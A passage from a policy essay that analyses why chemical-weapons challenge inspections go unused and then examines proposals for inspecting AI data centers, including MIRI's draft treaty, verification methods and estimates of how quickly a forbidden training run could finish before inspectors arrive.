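Coe and Vaynman's argument fits the record of use fairly well. New START let hosts hide the design of their warheads, the Stockholm Document let them close their bases to inspectors, and the IAEA mostly visits civilian sites. In each case, inspectors learned little beyond what they came to check. Iraq accepted far more exposure, but only under the threat of force. The right to a challenge inspection covers any building in the country, so it is the hardest to reconcile with military secrecy.

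Still, the argument better explains why a host would resist an inspection than why an accuser wouldn't request one. Managed access was supposed to make the chemical treaty's inspections tolerable, and Britain's trials suggested that a well-prepared host could protect its secrets at any site. The argument explains the lack of requests only if potential accusers also worried that their own sites would be inspected in return, which is the retaliation explanation again.

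### Exposing intelligence

The treaty calls for the requesting state to provide the information behind its suspicion. Even a request that leaves out the best evidence shows the accused state which building has drawn attention, and that state may then work out who talked or what a satellite can see. This is a good reason to keep quiet about a suspicion, and it may explain why some requests were never made. Only a few intelligence agencies would know of such cases, so their number is unknown.

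The need to protect intelligence is a poor explanation for the public cases. Striking Barzah with missiles revealed American interest in the building at least as clearly as requesting an inspection would have. In 1992 the United States gave the IAEA satellite images to support the case against North Korea. FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memorandum from a Washington advocacy group, drew its accusations from material that the United States and Israel had already disclosed.

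Israel can't request a challenge inspection of Iran, whatever its intelligence services know, because it has never ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would have to persuade a member state to make the request and stake that state's reputation on Israeli information.

### Cheaper substitutes

According to the 2018 yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, negotiators intended governments to use challenge inspections and the treaty's procedure for investigating alleged attacks rather than improvise. In Syria, governments improvised anyway. For the Salisbury and Navalny poisonings, laboratory analysis suited the evidence better, since laboratories could test blood samples without anyone entering Russia.

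Substitutes therefore explain the lack of a challenge inspection in many of the cases where someone had already used a chemical. They explain much less about why no one requested one over suspected stockpiles. The United States accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons for two decades, but it neither requested a challenge inspection nor arranged a comparable one. Written questions, such as those put to Sudan, can't show what is in a warehouse.

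Each substitution also makes the next request harder. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the longer the right goes unused, the more attention the first inspection will attract and the more people will expect of it. An inconclusive result would then do more damage to the right. In contrast, each Stockholm inspection made the next one more ordinary. Invoking either right was at first an accusation, and early habits may largely explain why only the Stockholm inspections became routine.

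### Doubt that evidence would remain

Inspectors might still find evidence of chemical weapons production after a five-day wait, even if the building had been emptied. Asada cites the arms control expert Michael Krepon, who thought that production was so hard to clean up that modern equipment would find traces in the reaction vessels even after extensive washing. If he was right, whether managed access would let inspectors reach the right vessel is a greater worry than the delay.

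How long evidence lasts doesn't explain why states used some fast inspection rights but not challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Missiles and tanks are hard to hide in a few hours, which suited the Stockholm and New START inspections. Uranium particles were still present when IAEA inspectors reached the Iranian sites seven months late. But sarin also leaves lasting traces, and no state requested a challenge inspection to look for them.

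The size of the violation may matter more. During the US ratification debate, some senators wanted the treaty to be able to detect a single ton of chemical agent, and Asada reports that the Geneva negotiators were said to have a similar figure in mind. An inspection designed to find tons in a depot is poorly suited to finding a single dose of nerve agent, or to chlorine, which has many civilian uses. Most of the best-documented violations since 2013 have involved one or the other, although Syria's hidden aerial bombs and the alleged munitions in Sudan are closer to what the drafters envisioned.

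### Must an accuser ask questions first?

Members also disagree about whether a government must try to settle the matter by asking questions before it may request a challenge inspection. Under the treaty's Article IX, states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to clear up doubts among themselves, but this is "without prejudice" to the right to request a challenge inspection.

Developing countries have read the sentence as requiring consultation first, with inspection as a last resort. Iran is among the most explicit, and its paper for the 2013 review conference, *Challenge Inspection and Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, would reserve the inspection for "exceptional circumstances." Developed countries, including members of the European Union, answer that "without prejudice" leaves the right intact at every stage, and that "should" expresses a preference,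 not a duty. Elsewhere, the article uses "shall" for duties, such as the Executive Council's duty to respond when a member asks it to clarify a situation.

A later paragraph of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Article IX supports the developed countries' position. If the council has not resolved a state's doubts within 60 days, the state may call for a special session of all members, "notwithstanding its right to request a challenge inspection." The drafters evidently assumed that the state still had that right while the slower procedure ran.

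The deadlines support the same conclusion. An accuser that had to exhaust every form of consultation first might wait ten days for a direct answer and then 60 more for the council. Limiting the wait after notice to 120 hours would make little sense if the accused had already had those 70 days to prepare.

Neutral readers have tended to favor the developed countries' interpretation, with some sympathy for the other side. Huang (1998), speaking for the OPCW in *Challenge Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the right absolute but said states should read it in the context of the whole article. A law journal article, *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, describes the scheme's procedures as progressively stronger steps. Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* concludes that a state may request an inspection at any stage of consultation, but that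 the treaty encourages it to treat inspection as a last resort. Asada considers the developed countries legally correct but finds some legitimacy in the opposing argument.

The dispute can't explain why no government has requested an inspection. Opponents would need 31 votes in the council to enforce their reading. Even on the strict reading, any of the governments that questioned Russia about Navalny, or those that questioned Sudan, could have gone on to request an inspection, because they had asked first. The dispute has probably done more harm by making an inspection sound like an extreme measure.

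### What the treaty data can show

Andersson Sundén and colleagues use an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Like Chennery and colleagues, they find that the parties to two-state treaties nearly always do the inspecting themselves, in 95 percent of cases. In treaties with more members, institutions provide the inspectors for 47 percent of the mechanisms. All ten clauses that protect satellites and other national technical means from interference are in two-state treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment.

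Governments don't neglect all the inspections they hand to an institution, since the IAEA sends out inspectors every day. But they have neglected challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which an institution carries out, while they used the New START inspections, which they carried out themselves.

Like Chennery and colleagues' figures, the percentages describe what treaties provide for, not what happened, so the paper's claim about great-power patrons rests on a reading of history. Several mechanisms may also come from one treaty, written by the same negotiators, so the sample has fewer independent cases than its size suggests. Few of the mechanisms are challenge inspections, so reclassifying two or three of them could change any pattern. Studying non-use would require a record of every time a government suspected a violation and had a right to inspect, including the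 times it did nothing. No such record is public, and intelligence agencies hold much of what it would contain.

### Deterrence or disuse

Defenders of the challenge inspection say that it can work without anyone requesting it. A government thinking of building a secret nerve agent plant knows that any other member could have inspectors inside within about five days of notice, and that its friends almost certainly couldn't block them. The risk lasts as long as the plant does, because a defector or a good satellite image could prompt a request at any time. That risk may persuade the government not to build the plant, or force it to build something smaller, more scattered and more expensive. Britain has counted imposing this kind of expense among the purposes of such inspections. On this view, a request is made only after deterrence has failed, so a long period without one is what we would expect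 to see if deterrence were working.

The threat of an inspection can deter cheating even if an inspection is unlikely. Suppose a government considering a secret plant expects a 10 percent chance of an inspection request, and a 50 percent chance that inspectors would then find the plant. Its chance of being caught this way is 5 percent, so the plant isn't worth building if the penalty would be more than 20 times the benefit. The penalty might be that large for a government that fears sanctions or air strikes.

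The record doesn't rule out a chance of that size. If there had been ten serious accusations since 1997, each with a 10 percent chance of leading to a request, the chance of no request would be 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent. If each accusation had a 30 percent chance of leading to a request, the chance of none would be about 3 percent. A cautious violator could reasonably consider a request unlikely but could not rule one out.

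The deterrence argument is reasonable, but it explains only why there might be few violations, not why governments that were convinced of a violation, and said so publicly, still made no request. In its 2013 paper, Iran goes further and argues that the lack of requests shows that existing channels work. But the United States accused Iran of chemical weapons violations ten years before that paper and again five years after it, so those channels had done little to resolve the accusations.

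Syria is the clearest failure, since it kept undeclared weapons and carried out repeated chemical attacks. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, suggests that Assad may have discounted the risk of a challenge inspection because there was no precedent for one. She recommends yearly practice inspections to make the threat of a real one more believable. Experts at Tucker's 2002 workshop had already feared that the right to inspect would lose credibility if it went unused.

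Britain drew the same conclusion and argued that challenge inspections would deter better if they were fairly frequent. India objected that entering another's house should not be a "casual, routine, repetitive activity." Asada proposed that a government start by requesting an inspection of a friendly country over a technical question, and Tucker suggested starting with the question of whether a particular plant should have been declared. A friendly inspection would make the procedure more familiar but would do less to persuade a hostile government that someone was prepared to confront it.

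An absence of requests could mean that the right deters violations or that it has fallen into disuse, and evidence of how violators plan could help distinguish the two. If deterrence works, they should plan around a possible visit, for example by keeping production equipment on trucks, limiting what they store in one place or rehearsing how to clear a site within five days. If the right has fallen into disuse, their planners should hardly mention it. A first real request would also be a test, because some governments that had been ignoring the threat might suddenly correct their declarations or move material, and intelligence agencies might notice.

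Many members have still not named a point of entry and don't seem to expect an inspection team to arrive, though a lot of them are probably small countries with nothing to hide.

The best evidence may come from Syria's former weapons experts, who have been talking to the OPCW since the fall of Assad. They had to decide what to hide and where, so they could say whether anyone in the program ever worried about a challenge inspection, and whether the government hid its weapons differently because of it. Their answers would cover only one country, with special inspection rules.

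## Proposals for inspecting AI data centers

No treaty lets one government inspect another's data centers. The most detailed proposal for such a right comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Its challenge inspections are modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

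### A draft treaty with 24-hour access

MIRI's draft bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for declaration. It also bans further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the host country must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the data center must approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission.

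The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could achieve what once took 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

Under one proposed treaty, countries would have to keep any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared building under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the treaty's technical body couldn't tell what the chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off. This rule is much stricter than managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

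Challenge inspections are for suspected violations, such as a warehouse full of undeclared chips. Any member can request one, and the Executive Council can also propose one based on analysis by the treaty's staff. Once the council calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let the team in. During those hours, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host up to 120 hours and doesn't let inspectors search people. But the searches would help only if officials reached the site quickly, and they couldn't stop data from leaving through a cable.

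Under MIRI's draft, no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, which is close to New START's quota of 18. New START inspectors didn't need a reason to visit, but the draft requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" for each inspection, so each one would still be an accusation.

### Who could say no

The 24 hours start only when the council has approved the inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for its decision. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and its decision would have to be unanimous. The draft doesn't exclude an accused state from the vote, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centers. Under the chemical treaty, blocking an inspection takes 31 votes. MIRI borrowed the term "challenge inspection" but requires a vote to approve an inspection instead of a vote to block it, and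 approval would be even harder to win than under the test ban treaty.

Another version of the text, *Article X* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority of the council. In a council of two, a majority is still both members, but if the council grew to five, three members could send inspectors to the United States over its objection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote. That wouldn't work with two members either, because nobody would be left to vote. The draft would need a rule that an inspection goes ahead unless enough other states object, and it's hard to imagine either government agreeing to that.

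The veto might do less damage than it seems to, because American and Chinese inspectors would already be working in each other's declared data centers, and each government would keep using its own intelligence services. A government that vetoed an inspection of its own warehouse would also look guilty, and the other side could respond with sanctions or try to disrupt the suspected project. Still, the right to inspect would be weakest between the United States and China, which need it most.

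The accuser would also have to know where to look. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with the power of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. To encourage informants to help find hidden chips, their draft requires members to offer asylum to people who report them, and to their families. An engineer who had worked in a hidden data center could provide its address, which is the kind of information the United States lacked when it accused Iran of hiding chemical weapons.

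The draft also has a slower procedure for disputes. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the accuser can ask the council for help, including a challenge inspection. The article on inspections doesn't require the accuser to use this procedure before requesting one. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have argued for decades over a similar pair of provisions, so the draft would be better if it specified whether the slower procedure must come first.

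### Alarms instead of accusers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international body that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any measurements that companies volunteered. An unusual pattern in the data would automatically trigger an inspection, so an inspection could begin without an accusation. States could still request inspections, and the most important data centers would receive routine visits. The proposal came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 that brought together about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students.

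The proposal leaves most details open. It doesn't specify what the treaty would forbid, whether anyone could stop an inspection, or how soon inspectors must get in, and it lists calibrating the triggers as future work.

The best precedent for an automatic trigger is the IAEA's complementary access, which the agency's staff can request without a government accusing anyone. An automatic trigger would go a step further, since even the staff wouldn't have to choose a target. It would also produce false alarms. If the agency checked 1,000 data centers every week and one check in 1,000 gave a false alarm, it would make 52 needless inspections a year. These visits would be expensive, but they might make inspections ordinary, as happened under the Stockholm Document.

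A government that knew what set off the alarm could try to stay just below the threshold. Alarms would also work much better at declared sites than at secret ones. A hidden data center with smuggled chips and its own generators would leave little trace in export records or grid data, and its owner would be unlikely to volunteer measurements. The agency would probably need a tip from a government to find it, as the IAEA did in North Korea in 1992. That government could at least pass on the tip privately and let the agency demand the inspection.

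Staffing would be another problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Good AI inspectors could leave for jobs at AI companies, whereas chemical weapons inspectors have few better-paid alternatives.

### What inspectors could check

Physical inspections need little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that access to buildings can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. Inspectors could begin by counting a data center's chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check in person, searches for hidden rooms,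 and infrared satellite images that could reveal an undeclared site by its heat. It also suggests checking whether the declared work is plausible. For instance, it would be suspicious if a major AI company said it had spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

| What inspectors examine | What it could show | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power the site has | Chips moved out before the visit |
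| Cabling | Whether many chips could train one model together | Faster cables removed beforehand and put back later |
| Power and heat | How hard the chips are working | Permitted work that uses a similar amount of power |
| Logs | What ran, when and on how many chips | Deleted or invented entries |
| A rerun of some logged work | Whether those entries are true | Forbidden work left out of the log |

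Because no single check would be enough, Scher and Thiergart suggest combining several to show that the operator has too few chip-hours unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run. Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s, and each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second during training. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 700,000 chip-hours. The site has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to confirm how it used at least 90 percent of them to rule out a violation that month. If the operator could spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to confirm how it used more than 99 percent of that year's chip-hours.

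Cabling may be easier to check. Inspectors could verify that chips are connected in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text between a finished model and its users, but not the much larger flow of data that groups must exchange to train a model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. But a new training technique that needed less communication between groups could defeat this method.

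Companies can also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centers with as few as 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. Inspectors visiting one of them would see only part of the run, so they might have to monitor fairly small sites too. There are hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centers, and more than 80 percent of the industry's electricity goes to work other than AI. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory onward than search for suspicious buildings, much as New START tracked missiles by serial number.

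*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) has a more modest plan, in which inspections would come late in the development of an international AI agency and cover only the largest data centers. Inspectors might check only a few randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. If the operator had tampered with one rack in 100, checking 100 random racks in a very large data center would give inspectors about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one tampered rack (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>), and checking 300 would give them about a 95 percent chance. Random selection suits rows of similar racks much better than it suited the laboratory in the 2002 chemical exercise.

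Researchers disagree about how much of this is possible now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable," though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an AI audit framework by Brundage and colleagues, whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of chips, and continuous monitoring to catch deliberate deception. They consider that level not yet feasible. Both judgments can be right, because counting chips is easier than proving that a hostile government hasn't altered them.

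### When the evidence is also the secret

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host log off its computers before inspectors enter. In a data center, that would hide most of the evidence. The same chips might hold an AI company's training methods, its customers' records and a military planning tool, and inspectors would have to find out what the chips had been doing without learning any of those secrets.

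MIRI's draft protects sensitive data partly through rules of conduct. Inspectors reviewing a declared run would see its data under supervision and couldn't take any data or storage devices away. Military and intelligence data centers could rely more on automated monitoring and let foreigners into less of the site. That exception may be necessary to win the armed forces' support, but a government planning a secret training run would probably choose one of these sites for it.

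A technical form of managed access would let inspectors get an answer without seeing the underlying data. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes *confidential computing*, a feature of recent chips. Both sides review a program, which then runs on data the inspectors can't read and outputs only the result. In principle, the program could report only whether a training run had exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The board warns that confidential computing is probably not secure against every government.

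Inspectors might struggle to tell whether the machine was working properly, as with the OPCW's "blinding" software. They would have more reason to worry than the OPCW's chemists, because the host would own the machine that produced the results.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin School report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes installing simple, special-purpose hardware in data centers to record evidence of what the chips have done. A separate data center that both sides had checked would analyze sensitive material without revealing it. The report compares several kinds of agreement instead of drafting one treaty. It concludes that governments couldn't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort.

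MIRI's researchers, however, believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. Aaron Scher contributed to both documents, which differ more over politics than technology. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover this work without exposing it. MIRI assumes governments will be so alarmed by AI that they would let foreign inspectors work beside their chips. That access can replace much of the missing technology, but if governments are less alarmed, inspectors will probably have to wait for the hardware.

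MIRI's confidence also rests on an August 2025 judgment that using existing AI models couldn't do much to speed up the creation of more dangerous ones. That is harder to believe in late 2026 than it was then. If finished models can do important AI research, inspectors would have to check how people use them as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues admit that checking use is much harder.

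### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines a treaty between the United States and China that allows large training runs but requires each side to declare them in advance. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run technical secretariat would compare them with lists of chips and request managed access if something looked wrong. Daley doesn't say whether either government could stop such a visit.

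Even a series of routine reports on chip use might let a rival work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computers are and how quickly it could mobilize them in a crisis. The rival could also store the reports and extract more from them later with better software. A cautious government would therefore release less data. The other side would then be less sure that the government was complying and would demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying. Daley builds here on Coe and Vaynman's account of why arms control is rare.

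Domestic politics can make this worse. Daley recalls that opponents of a nuclear test ban used the real possibility of hiding an explosion in a cavity to argue that no ban could be verified. Opponents of an AI treaty could similarly cite every imaginable way to hide a training run, and each new demand for proof would require more intrusive monitoring.

The argument is persuasive for records that reveal more when combined with other information, but weaker where inspectors can measure one thing and little else. Russia and the United States let each other count warheads because a cover hid the design, however good an inspector's eyesight was. A limit on cable speed may be the nearest equivalent in a data center, since inspectors can check it without reading any code. Daley himself wants monitoring that separates proof of compliance from other information, in a way the inspected side can verify.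 He expects this to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

He also calls for a "rapid challenge process," monitoring during training, and penalties that increase with the seriousness of a violation. He doesn't give a deadline in hours, but he says inspectors must discover a forbidden run before someone has finished and copied the model, because after that they provide "information, not a warning."

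### What exists in late 2026

The main American arrangement is an accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves."

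In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies choose their own auditors, and the agreement gives foreign governments no right to send any.

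In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which creates no right to inspect AI data centers. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed.

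Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). One possible starting point is a reporting system that the UN Scientific Advisory Board described in 2025 and considered technically feasible. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a very capable model, and cloud companies would check the notification before renting them the chips. Governments would learn about declared training runs this way, but someone would still have to look for undeclared ones.

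Evaluators inside AI companies are the closest thing to resident inspectors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can have narrow passages removed. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organizations. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

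A treaty obliged the Soviet Union to accept American inspectors at Votkinsk, whereas the AI companies chose to invite these evaluators. The evaluators represent no foreign government and have no right to enter anyone else's data center. Their work could still help treaty drafters, because each disagreement over what to remove from a report is a small real-world test of managed access at an AI company.

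## Could inspectors reach a data center before a training run ends?

The size of a forbidden training run and the number of chips used mostly determine whether inspectors could find it in time, as Daley wants. The leading AI companies train their models for months, so even the test ban treaty's nine-day timetable would be fast enough. But a run just over the limit in MIRI's draft treaty would take a cluster of 100,000 chips about seven hours.

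### How long runs last

Companies seldom publish how long a training run takes, so most of the figures below are estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an outside estimate from *GPT-6* (Thompson, 2026).

| Model | Released | FLOP | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 95 days |
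| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 89 days |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 90 days |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG) | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 133 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Not published | About six months, plus later stages |

A developer largely decides how long a training run lasts by choosing how many chips to use. Grok 3 took almost 17 times as much computation to train as GPT-4 but slightly less time, because xAI used far more chips. The training run for EXAONE 4.0 was less than 1 percent the size of Grok 3's but took six weeks longer. A government in a hurry could shorten a run by using more chips.

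OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive gave a similar number and said OpenAI planned to bring 400,000 chips online for what comes next.

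Frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they would stop getting longer around 2027, at about nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. The post *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* disputes two assumptions behind that limit. Whether or not the limit holds, the trend toward longer frontier runs gives inspectors more time to arrive before a run ends.

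The later stages of training are harder for inspectors to recognize. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. This stage starts from an existing model and consists largely of running it, so from outside it can look like ordinary use. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less computation to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put so much of its effort into these later stages.

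A company's other research also makes a forbidden run harder to spot. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models. An inspector who arrived during a forbidden run might have to pick it out from dozens of legitimate experiments.

### The calculation

The amount of computation a cluster has done is

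FLOP done = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second (roughly that of an Nvidia H100), would perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second if training achieved 40 percent of the peak. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would then take 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. The size and length of Grok 3's training run imply a similar speed of 4.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second.

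The largest cluster in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the record has since doubled about every seven months. In May 2026 it was about 760,000 *H100 equivalents* (the computing power of that many H100s), and Epoch AI projected that another site, Colossus 2, would reach 1.1 million in July. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site that November, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than San Diego draws on average. One million H100 equivalents is therefore a fair round number for a current cluster.

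| Size of run (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup>, MIRI's limit on further training | 2.9 days | 6.9 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup>, MIRI's limit on new runs | 29 days | 2.9 days | 6.9 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's threshold for declaration | 9.5 months | 29 days | 2.9 days | 6.9 hours |
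| 10<sup>26</sup> | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |

The 40 percent is an assumption, and real figures vary. Meta (2026) reported in August that training its advertising model reached only 20 to 25 percent of the peak, even after the company had doubled its efficiency. At 20 percent, all the times in the table would double. But many chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, which would shorten the times.

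The shortest times are also unrealistic because each training step starts from the result of the last, so a small run can't use a million chips efficiently. Anyone is unlikely to complete a 10<sup>24</sup> run in 42 minutes, though an afternoon seems possible.

The calculation is more reliable for larger runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. If Microsoft did them one after another, each would take about 31 hours, compared with three months for the original.

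### Which runs inspectors could catch

The next table shows how much a cluster could compute while inspectors waited to get in.

| Timetable | Wait | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA complementary access, during another visit | 2 hours | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| MIRI's draft, after the council agrees | 24 hours | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
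| New START, from notice | 61 hours | 8.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Chemical treaty, from notice | 120 hours | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Test ban treaty, from request | 9 days | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Some of these waits are longer when counted from the request. In the 2002 chemical exercise, the request came 20 hours before the notice, which makes the wait 140 hours. The smaller cluster would do about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in that time. The council could argue for weeks before MIRI's 24 hours begin.

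Inspectors could easily reach a data center before the end of a training run as long as Grok 3's. If a government requested an inspection at a random moment during a 90-day run, inspectors on a five-day timetable would have a 94 percent chance of arriving before the run ended ((90 − 5) ÷ 90). On a nine-day timetable, the chance would be 90 percent. For a 29-day run, the chances fall to 83 and 69 percent. Inspectors on either timetable would arrive too late for a 2.9-day run, even if the government filed its request in the first minute.

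Inspectors with either treaty's powers could therefore reach a months-long run in time, but not a run just over 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on a large cluster. On 100,000 chips, MIRI's 24 hours would be fast enough for some 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP runs but too slow for any run near MIRI's own limit. Someone also has to notice the run first. If intelligence agencies took a month to become suspicious, even the fastest inspectors would arrive too late for a 29-day run.

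Inspectors could arrive in time and still miss a training run, because the host can pause it. Developers regularly save the state of a model in training so that they can restart after a breakdown. A host that received notice could do the same, run something harmless during the visit and resume training afterward. According to Thompson, OpenAI paused Astra's reinforcement learning on August 14, 2026, and resumed it on August 28. That two-week pause was longer than the chemical treaty's slowest inspection schedule, which runs eight and a half days from the notice to the inspectors' departure.

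A training run may also extend beyond a single inspection perimeter. Meta's Prometheus cluster is to span several data center buildings in one region, and in February Meta (2026) described a network that can connect chips in different regions. A run could also use only a small part of a very large site that serves many customers. A secret run on 5 percent of a million chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 14 hours, while the other 95 percent continued their declared work.

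### Hidden clusters are slower

These calculations assume a giant data center, but a government that wanted to cheat might prefer a small one that nobody knew about, even though training there would take longer. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take 29 days on 1,000 H100s and about five years on 16, the most that MIRI's draft would allow outside a declared building.

An undeclared site needs about 5,800 H100s to finish a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run within the chemical treaty's 120 hours, and about 29,000 to finish within MIRI's 24 hours. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100 equivalents or more. Smaller sites are harder to find, but they take longer to finish a run, which gives inspectors more time. A site with between about 5,800 and 10,000 H100s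 might escape the satellites and still finish within 120 hours.

The chips for such a site could come from a large pool. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house 15 percent of them, though it had looked only for large sites, and had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. About 4.5 million had no identified owner, including 1.1 million that it attributed to China. One percent of those 4.5 million, or 45,000 chips, could complete a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run in about 15 hours if each matched an H100.

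At an undeclared site, however, inspectors may not need to arrive during the training run. If the agreement forbids keeping more than 16 H100s in an undeclared building, a hall full of chips is a violation even if the chips are idle, just as a missile in the wrong place was under New START. Five days' notice would still let the host remove some of the chips. Nvidia's current racks hold 72 each, so 5,800 chips fill about 80 racks. A government could probably truck those away before the inspectors took over the gates, but it would have more trouble explaining the empty hall with its power lines and cooling equipment.

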